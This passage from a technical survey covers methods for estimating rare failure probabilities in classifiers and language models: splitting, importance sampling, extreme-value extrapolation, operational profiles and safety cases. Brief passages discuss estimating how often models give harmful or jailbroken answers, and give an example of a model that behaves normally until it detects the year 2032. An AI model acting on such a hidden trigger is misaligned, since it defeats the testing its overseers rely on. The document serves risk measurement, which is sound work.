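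A GA-AMLS run uses 2,000 samples, keeps the top 40% at each level and makes 900 moves per sample to refill the population. Estimating a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 22 refills, or 40 million scorings. Simple Monte Carlo would need 100 billion runs of the whole model to estimate the same probability with a relative error of 10%. At $10^{-5}$, it would need only 10 million runs, compared with 22 million scorings for GA-AMLS, although each scoring takes less computation than a full model run.

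### A benchmark with known answers

The test problems come from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). They cover three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, including English, Spanish and hexadecimal text. The tokens in each prompt are drawn independently. To get the reference probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran the models on $2^{32}$ random prompts (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution and counted how often each token was the model's top prediction. Parulekar and Liu tested 256 tokens per distribution with reference probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$.

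GA-AMLS was compared with three of Wu and Hilton's estimators. Two of these, ITGIS and MHIS, use importance sampling to search for prompts that favour the target token. For the rarest tokens, they often find no prompt that produces the token and estimate its probability as zero.

*Quadratic logit decomposition*, or QLD, uses whitened activations instead. It splits each activation into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion combinations, from which it estimates how often the model would output the target token. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. If a large part in the target's direction usually comes with a remainder that favours another token, recombination separates them and creates successes that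 real prompts would not produce. QLD overestimated in the tests, especially for the rarest tokens.

### How to score an estimate

Ordinary squared error is a poor way to compare these methods. If the true probability is $10^{-7}$, an estimate of zero has a smaller squared error than an estimate of $3 \times 10^{-7}$, even though the latter is close to the right order of magnitude.

Wu and Hilton scored estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, $q/p - \ln(q/p) - 1$, where $q$ is the true probability and $p$ the estimate. The loss depends only on the ratio $q/p$, but it is infinite when the estimate is zero. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula whose constants they fitted to the known true probabilities, which a tester who needs an estimate would not have. Importance sampling did best in their comparison.

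Parulekar and Liu leave the estimates alone and change the loss to

$$B(q, p) = \int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt .$$

They multiply it by $q^{\alpha-2}$ so that the same relative error costs about the same for every token. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite at zero, and $\alpha$ sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With $\varepsilon$ left out, the costs are:

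| Estimate | Cost at $\alpha = 1.5$ | Cost at $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

The column for $\alpha = 2$ is the Itakura–Saito loss.

The loss for a zero estimate depends on $\varepsilon$. With the value used for $\alpha = 1.5$, returning zero for a probability of $10^{-7}$ gives a loss of about 330. The average losses of the two importance samplers therefore depend heavily on $\varepsilon$.

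Without the factor $q^{\alpha-2}$, the loss is a *proper scoring rule*, so someone unsure about $q$ minimises their expected loss by reporting its mean. The factor changes the best report when $\alpha = 1.5$. For someone who considers failure rates of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ equally likely, the mean is $5 \times 10^{-6}$, but reporting $10^{-7}$ minimises the expected loss. At $\alpha = 2$, the factor equals 1, so the loss is a proper scoring rule.

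### The ranking reverses

These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

| Model | QLD, $\alpha = 1.5$ | GA-AMLS, $\alpha = 1.5$ | QLD, $\alpha = 2$ | GA-AMLS, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| Two layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, GA-AMLS performs best on all three models, though only narrowly on the two-layer model. The margin there is narrow because of hexadecimal text, without which the averages would be 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD. The importance samplers did much worse, with averages between 225 and 707.

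Even the lowest of these average losses, 17.3, is large. A method that was wrong by a factor of about 110 on every token would have the same average. The typical error is smaller than that, because large errors dominate the average.

At $\alpha = 2$, QLD scores best on all three models because it tends to overestimate. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its estimates are sometimes far too low. Underestimating one token 10,000-fold adds almost 40 to the average loss over 256 tokens, while QLD's average loss is about 5 on most distributions. Parulekar and Liu conclude that QLD may suit an audit of catastrophic risks, and GA-AMLS a setting where false alarms are a serious problem. QLD is also much faster. On the two-layer model, an estimate took 1.3 seconds with QLD, 408 with GA-AMLS, and 72 and 132 with the importance samplers.

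### Where the errors come from

Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 tokens. The runs agreed closely, with a typical spread of no more than about 26% within each setting. But the errors varied widely from token to token, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of between 5 and more than 1,000. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, as it is when the runs miss a failure region.

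Slow Markov chains do not seem to be the main cause of the underestimates. In representative runs, samples lost most of their resemblance to earlier ones within tens of moves, and each sample had 900 moves. The prior is a more likely cause. On 12 tokens with hexadecimal prompts, a normal prior made 11 of the estimates at least 1,000 times too low. A Student-t prior did so for six tokens with ten degrees of freedom, one with five (the standard choice), and none with three. A prior that lets several coordinates be extreme together also fixed the one failure under the standard prior. That is only one token, but it suggests that treating the coordinates as independent causes some of the error.

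The printed algorithm adds two mismatches. Each coordinate of the prior has a variance of 5/3, but whitening gives the recorded activations a variance of 1. The first population consists of recorded activations and later ones follow the prior, so the final product combines fractions from two different distributions.

Even with an accurate density, the chain can reach activations that no text produces. Parulekar and Liu call this a fundamental limitation of activation-space methods, including QLD, and recommend checking the results with real inputs.

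The reference probabilities are uncertain too. If a target token has a probability of $10^{-9}$, 4.3 billion prompts produce it about four times on average, which gives a relative error of about 48%. At $10^{-8}$, the error is 15%. The benchmark also selects tokens by their counts, so it includes some with a true probability below $10^{-9}$ that happened to appear more often than expected. Their reference probabilities are too high, which makes a correct estimate look too low.

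This noise does not explain the overall pattern. GA-AMLS still had the lower loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ on all three models for tokens with reference probabilities between about $10^{-8}$ and $5 \times 10^{-8}$, where the references are more reliable. Above about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, QLD did better on the two larger models. Splitting therefore has the greatest advantage for rare tokens, where counting is least practical.

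These results all concern a single output token after a series of unrelated tokens, in models with at most four layers. Parulekar and Liu have not tested whether their prior fits the activations of a modern model, or whether the method works with natural prompts and longer answers.

### Subset simulation on whole prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies Au and Beck's component-wise Markov chain to prompts. Each sample is a list of independent standard normal numbers. A fixed formula turns the list into one point for each position in the prompt, in the space where a separate language model represents tokens as vectors. The token nearest to each point fills that position. The tester needs nothing from the target model except its response.

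The scores measure a response's length and repetitiveness, so every response has a measurable distance from the threshold. Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models for excessive length and repetition, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessive length only. They found problems in every model, with as few as 200 evaluations. With a level probability of 0.1, 200 evaluations are enough for about two populations of 100, which would reach a probability of about 1 in 100 with a relative error of at least 42%.

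The formula also produces strings of tokens that few users would type, and the set of prompts depends on which separate model is used. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as failure rates in real use.

Many failures have no natural score like length. *SCARCE* learns one from labelled examples by measuring how close an input's internal representation is to those of known failures. For language models, it first estimates the probability of a stand-in event $A$, that the learned score exceeds a threshold, and then corrects it to get the probability of a true failure $T$:

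$$P(T) = P(A)\,\frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(A \mid T)} .$$

Suppose $A$ has a probability of 1 in 1,000, half of the inputs in $A$ are true failures, and $A$ contains 80% of all true failures. The corrected estimate is 0.000625. In a test on attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values had a margin of error of about 28%. The result covers only cases where at least one user in 1,000 was adversarial. The correction also relies on labelled failures, so it can miss types of failure that are not labelled.

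Evolutionary prompt search breeds new prompts from the most successful ones. It finds failures but does not estimate their probability, because its prompts no longer follow the input distribution.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

When the prompt is fixed, the model itself can supply the Markov chain's moves. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, cut an answer at a random token and let the model write a new ending. They sample from a "tilted" distribution that makes extreme scores more common:

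$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{1}{Z(\lambda)}\,e^{-\lambda \phi(y)}\,p(y) .$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, $\phi(y)$ is the score and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative $\lambda$ favours high scores.

Since the model generates the new ending, the model's probabilities cancel in the Metropolis–Hastings rule. If all answers have the same length, the chain accepts a new answer $y'$ with probability $\min\{1, e^{-\lambda(\phi(y')-\phi(y))}\}$. With $\lambda = -1$, it always accepts a move from a score of 4 to one of 6, and accepts the reverse 14% of the time. Weighting each sample by $Z(\lambda)\,e^{\lambda\phi(y)}$ recovers the original probabilities. Dorman and colleagues estimate the unknown $Z$ values by combining samples from several values of $\lambda$. The same moves would also work in subset simulation, which would accept any new answer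 that scores above the current level.

Dorman and colleagues tested a model with 8 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, and asked how often its text is hard to read. They measured difficulty with a standard readability formula based on characters per word and words per sentence. With about 400 million tokens generated per method, tilted sampling reached probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling did. One extreme output contained an invented word that repeats "ru" more than 50 times. The model gave such repetitive text a surprisingly high probability, although nothing like it appears in ordinary stories.

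The estimates for the rarest outputs are rough. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of them by nearly 100%, but Dorman and colleagues think they probably have the right order of magnitude. They also warn that when a failure is either present or absent, the method needs a smoother score to stand in for it.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method closer to Kahn's original particle splitting. It shifts sampling effort towards promising unfinished answers by copying them. The copies soon differ because the model draws the next tokens at random. It is hard to tell from an unfinished answer whether a failure is getting closer.

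Importance sampling avoids this problem because it only requires judging finished answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use it in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that the original model is 10,000 times less likely to give therefore counts as 1/10,000 of a failure.

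Testing each request only once can miss rare harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 requests. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling matched the estimates from these large samples with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

That check doesn't cover very rare failures. It leaves out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and an estimate from that many samples has a relative error of 100% when the true probability is $10^{-4}$. However many samples the tester draws, the measured failure probability can't fall much below $10^{-4}$ if the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. The method also needs access to the model's weights.

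Rewording a request without changing its meaning can shift the estimate by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for the original wording and 0.0015 for the most harmful of 25 alternatives. The lower figure is far too small to check by counting, and the altered model may have missed the most likely harmful answers. But when Angell and colleagues sampled directly from the wordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared sooner. An accurate estimate for one prompt may therefore be of little use in predicting the risk from a slightly different one.

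### Extrapolating from more common failures

Jones and colleagues address the variation between prompts by extrapolation. They estimate the probability $Q$ of a bad answer for each query in a test set, then use *extreme value theory*, the statistics of unusually large values, to predict the highest $Q$ among many more queries. For $n$ independent queries from the same distribution,

$$P\big(\max_i Q_i > \tau\big) = 1 - P(Q \le \tau)^n .$$

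If one query in 10,000 has a $Q$ above 0.5, a set of 10,000 queries has a 63% chance of containing at least one such query. A test set of 1,000 queries probably contains none. The tester must then infer how common such queries are by extending the trend in the highest values observed.

The forecasts work only if the test queries resemble the future ones and the trend continues. Jones and colleagues suggest checking how well the extreme-value curve fits in each case and adding uncertainty estimates to them.

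Angell and colleagues point out that Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed answer as a stand-in for $Q$ because sampling whole answers took too much computation. Angell and colleagues used their own estimates of $Q$ instead. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% to predict the highest risks in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because the second group was only 2.3 times as large and both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests.

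The forum post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* extrapolates across models instead of queries. It measures the failure rate in altered models that fail often and extends the trend to the original model. If equal steps toward the original model lower the rate from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%, the next step would give 0.01%. The post warns that this pattern is an empirical finding and may not hold elsewhere.

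Extrapolation and splitting both struggle with failures that have a sudden trigger. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its earlier answers may give no warning, much like a score that jumps to the failure threshold without rising first. Hilton therefore considers methods that examine a model's internals more promising than those that only observe its behaviour.

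GA-AMLS and QLD use only the final activation. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2026) instead calculated approximately how random inputs spread through every layer of a very wide network, without sampling. In some cases this was more accurate than simple Monte Carlo, including for low-probability events. But Parulekar and Liu note that the networks Wu and colleagues studied had random weights, while a language model's weights are trained.

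## What does a small estimated probability say about safety in use?

Even an exact failure probability holds only for the input distribution the tester chose. For photographs, that distribution is usually uniform noise in a norm ball, with an independent random change to every pixel value. Wang and colleagues call such choices merely illustrative. Real disturbances are often different, since camera noise can be stronger in the dark parts of a picture and motion blur depends on how fast an object moves.

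The simplified linear classifier shows how much this can matter. Suppose each of its $d = 3{,}072$ pixel values has a weight of 1 and can change by at most $r$. Under independent uniform noise, the largest possible change in the score is 96 standard deviations. If the classifier fails at half that change, it is 48 standard deviations from failure.

To bound the probability that the total change $S$ reaches a threshold $t$, we can use Markov's inequality, by which a positive quantity exceeds $k$ times its mean with a probability of at most $1/k$. Applied to $e^{\theta S}$ for any $\theta > 0$, it gives

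$$P(S \ge t) \le e^{-\theta t}\left(\frac{\sinh \theta r}{\theta r}\right)^{d} \le \exp\left(-\theta t + \frac{\theta^2 d r^2}{6}\right),$$

because $\sinh(x)/x$ never exceeds $e^{x^2/6}$. The best choice is $\theta = 3t/(dr^2)$. With $t = dr/2$, the bound becomes $e^{-3d/8} = e^{-1152}$, or about $10^{-500}$. The exact probability is lower still, below $10^{-540}$.

Suppose instead that the light changes, so that every pixel value shifts by the same random amount between $-r$ and $r$. All of these images lie in the same norm ball as before. The classifier fails whenever the shift exceeds $r/2$, which happens 25% of the time.

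A tester doesn't have to be badly wrong about the input distribution for this to matter. If a fraction $a$ of inputs comes from another distribution with failure probability $p_1$, the overall probability is

$$p = (1-a)\,p_0 + a\,p_1,$$

where $p_0$ is the probability that the tester measured. If one photograph in a million has the change in brightness, $p$ is at least $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, however small $p_0$ is. To claim a failure probability of $10^{-12}$ in real use, the tester would have to know that fewer than four photographs in a trillion have such a change.

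### Weighting inputs by how often they occur

Software engineers call the probability distribution of the inputs that a system receives in use its *operational profile*. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains its importance with an old study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

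Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, applied this idea to neural networks. They divided the possible inputs into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. The overall probability of a misclassification is then

$$p = \sum_i w_i\,p_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability that the network misclassifies a random input from that cell. For images, they compressed each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated from these how common different pictures are, and used subset simulation to measure the failure probability under noise.

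On MNIST, the weights lowered the average over cells from 10.7% to 3.7%, because the network failed more often on unusual digits. On CIFAR-10, they lowered it only from 23.8% to 23.4%. But these weights describe how common an image is in the data set, which may differ from how common it is in any real use. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect balanced data so that a network performs well on every class, including those that are rare in operation. They also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed within a cell, so the problem with uniform noise remains inside each cell.

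The weighted sum also limits what subset simulation can contribute. If 1% of inputs fall in cells where the network fails 10% of the time, those cells alone add 0.001 to the total. The total is then almost the same whether the other cells have failure probabilities of $10^{-8}$ or $10^{-40}$.

Untested cells are a bigger problem, because images have far too many cells to test them all. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing the most common ones until they cover, for example, 99% of use. If the tester then assumes that the network fails in every untested cell, the upper limit on the failure probability can't fall below 1%. Using the average of the tested cells instead gives a lower figure, but it assumes that networks handle rare inputs as well as common ones.

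Many cells also contain no labelled example. For these, the method treats the network's most frequent answer as correct, so a cell where the network always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly reliable.

The published confidence limits should also be read with care. In a test with two-dimensional inputs and 62,500 cells, the estimate was 0.004891 with a variance of 0.000004, and the 97.5% upper limit was 0.004899. A variance of 0.000004 means a standard deviation of 0.002, which would put the limit at about 0.0088. The printed limit seems to add 1.96 times the variance instead of the standard deviation, unless the column labelled variance lists standard deviations. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the work, repeats these figures.

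### Estimating the profile itself

A usage log covers common inputs well and rare ones poorly. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts Good–Turing estimation to measure how much of a model's use falls in situations that its data barely cover. The basic method uses the share of logged inputs whose kind appears exactly once to estimate the chance that the next input will be of a new kind. If 300 of 10,000 logged requests are the only ones of their kind, that estimate is 3%.

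*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses the imprecise Dirichlet model to give a range of possible profiles instead of a single one. If a kind of request appears $m$ times in a log of $M$ requests, the model puts its probability between $m/(M+s)$ and $(m+s)/(M+s)$, where $s$ sets how cautious the estimate is. With $s = 2$, a kind that never appears among 1,000 requests could still make up about 0.2% of use. If it does, and the system always fails on it, the overall failure probability is at least 0.2%.

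A language model's reliability can depend as much on the mix of tasks as on the model. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions were of the easier kind, the model would fail on about 13% of all their questions. For a second user with the opposite mix, it would fail on about 41%. The chance of ten correct answers in a row would be 26% for the first user and 0.5% for the second.

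A genetic algorithm can also account for the profile. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts its searches from images that are both common and likely to be vulnerable. The algorithm alternates between two fitness functions, one that favours misclassification and one that favours changes people would hardly notice. The failures it finds are more relevant to real use than those an unrestricted search finds.

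### Attackers do not draw at random

An attacker can make the linear classifier fail by raising every pixel value by $r/2$, although independent noise would make it fail with a probability below $e^{-1152}$. Even an attacker who doesn't know the weights can find which way to move each pixel value with only 3,073 runs, one for the original image and one for each value.

Webb and colleagues concede that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failing input may matter more than how common failing inputs are. In one of their experiments, subset simulation stopped at a probability of $e^{-250}$, and the linear classifier would easily have passed that test.

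A system can therefore have a low estimated failure probability and still be very weakly defended against attack. Suppose the linear classifier fails when the score rises by 5% of the largest possible change. That rise is 4.8 standard deviations, so random noise causes a failure about once in 1.3 million draws, but an attacker can cause one with only a twentieth of the permitted noise.

However, a worst-case test gives the same result for this classifier and the earlier one, which fails only at 50% of the largest change, because an attacker who may use all the permitted noise defeats both. Under independent sensor noise, one fails about once in 1.3 million images and the other practically never. This difference matters for a camera that nobody is trying to fool. Webb and colleagues argue that many failures arise by chance, and that it is often unrealistic to expect a large network to have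 no failing input near any photograph. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly describes training against the worst case as overly conservative and proposes making networks robust to most perturbations instead of all.

Zhao's 2025 guide uses worst cases for security and failure probabilities for safety. This division is useful but incomplete, because an attack on a car's vision system can injure people just as a chance failure can. A tester who bases a safety claim on a failure probability therefore also needs evidence about who can influence the inputs.

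### From a probability to failures per day

If a system fails once in a billion uses and people use it a billion times a day, the expected number of failures is one a day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{10^9} \approx 1 - e^{-1} = 63\%.$$

The chance of at least one failure over a week is 99.9%. To keep that chance below 1% over a year, the failure probability would have to be under about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. These figures also depend on how accurate the estimate is. The daily chance is 39% if the true probability is half the estimate, and 86% if it is twice the estimate. If subset simulation missed the main failure region and the estimate is 110 times too low, there will be about 110 failures a day.

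*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure probabilities by the number of queries in the same way, and states the assumption that queries are independent. The 63% chance of at least one failure in a day depends on that assumption, but the expected number of failures does not. Suppose failures come in batches of a thousand because a thousand people copy the same prompt on the same day. The average is still one failure a day, but about 999 days in 1,000 pass without any, so a short trial would probably show no failures.

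The paper's tests used 9,000 answers per model, 100 for each of 90 prompts. Even if none of them were failures, the failure probability on those prompts could be as high as 1 in 3,000. At a billion similar queries a day, that rate would produce more than 300,000 failures daily.

### What each kind of evidence establishes

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. The last, they write, matters for acceptance and certification. They treat formal verification, which proves that no failure exists, as a separate field. The results of these methods support different claims:

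| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A search finds a failure | Failures exist | How often they happen, and whether worse ones exist |
| A search finds no failure | Nothing certain | Whether a better search would find one |
| No failure in $n$ independent draws | With 95% confidence, $p$ is below about $3/n$ | Whether real inputs follow the same distribution |
| Subset simulation gives a small $p$ | An estimate of $p$, and failing examples if the run reaches the threshold | Whether the run missed a failure region, and whether real inputs follow the same distribution |
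| Formal verification succeeds | No failure exists in the stated region | What happens outside the region |

The limit of $3/n$ follows from the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ draws. If the failure probability is $p$, this chance is $(1-p)^n$, or approximately $e^{-pn}$, which falls to about 5% when $p = 3/n$.

Subset simulation's final estimate gives no comparable upper limit on the failure probability. Under ideal conditions the estimate is unbiased, so by Markov's inequality there is at most a 5% chance that it is more than 20 times too high, but no similar bound limits how far it can be too low. An upper limit can come only from the first population, because only those samples are drawn independently from the input distribution. If none of 1,000 such samples fails, the upper limit is 0.3% at 95% confidence, even if the final estimate is $10^{-12}$.

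A search that finds no failures is even weaker evidence of safety than a small estimated probability. Mu and Lim note that even a small black-and-white image of a digit can have more than $10^{200}$ possible neighbours, and that an attack explores only a small portion of them.

Formal verification avoids these problems where it works, but Corso and colleagues point out that it often scales badly and that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for it. A proof that covers only part of a norm ball is also of little use for estimating a probability. Zhao and colleagues suggest using such a proof to set a cautious value for a cell's misclassification probability. Their paper gives this value as the proportion of the cell that the proof covers, but it should be the proportion that the proof doesn't cover. With 3,072 pixel values, a proof that reaches 90% of the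 way to the edge in every direction covers only $0.9^{3072}$ of the volume, or about $10^{-141}$. The cautious value is then practically 1, even though random noise may almost never cause a failure.

### How safety cases use such numbers

Engineers usually defend the safety of a critical system with a *safety case*, a structured argument that links claims about the system to evidence. A neural network's estimated failure probability can be only one part of that argument. In the 2025 guide, Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human supervision. Zhao considers it an open question how to get rigorously from a network's robustness to a claim about the system.

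Dong and colleagues used an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables as an example. They listed what could go wrong, then drew a *fault tree*, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into an accident. In one branch, the robot misclassifies an object, navigates erratically and comes too close to the equipment. Suppose the network misclassifies one object in 1,000 and a backup that uses sound fails on one in 100. If the two failures are independent, both happen on one object in 100,000. If the conditions that cause the network to fail always disable the backup too, both happen on one in 1,000. We could not tell which is the case from a more precise estimate for the network alone.

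The robot also needs a safety target. Dong and colleagues propose requiring it to be at least as safe as the human divers or remote operators it replaces, but they warn that a lack of records on human performance may prevent this comparison.

Some standards set numerical targets. For safety functions that are rarely needed, the strictest of the four levels in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, requires the average probability of failure when the function is needed to be below $10^{-4}$. About 30,000 independent and realistic tests without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence, so a tester with a fast model could check it by counting failures. Making the tests realistic is harder. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats a careful description of the input distribution as a key requirement for defining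 a system's intended operating conditions.

For language models, Zhao proposes stating reliability claims for a particular group of users and a particular version of the service. In a hypothetical example, a company accepts a customer-support system for billing disputes only if the 95% upper limit on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5% per conversation. If no serious failures occur, 119 independent conversations are enough. If the testers hold ten conversations with each customer and the outcomes for one customer have a correlation of 0.5, they need about 650 conversations in total. The claim also requires a reliable way to recognise serious failures, and the company must reassess it when the model, its instructions or its users change. Zhao adds that even a well-supported reliability claim doesn't replace separate arguments about safety and security, and that nobody has yet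 validated the approach as a whole.
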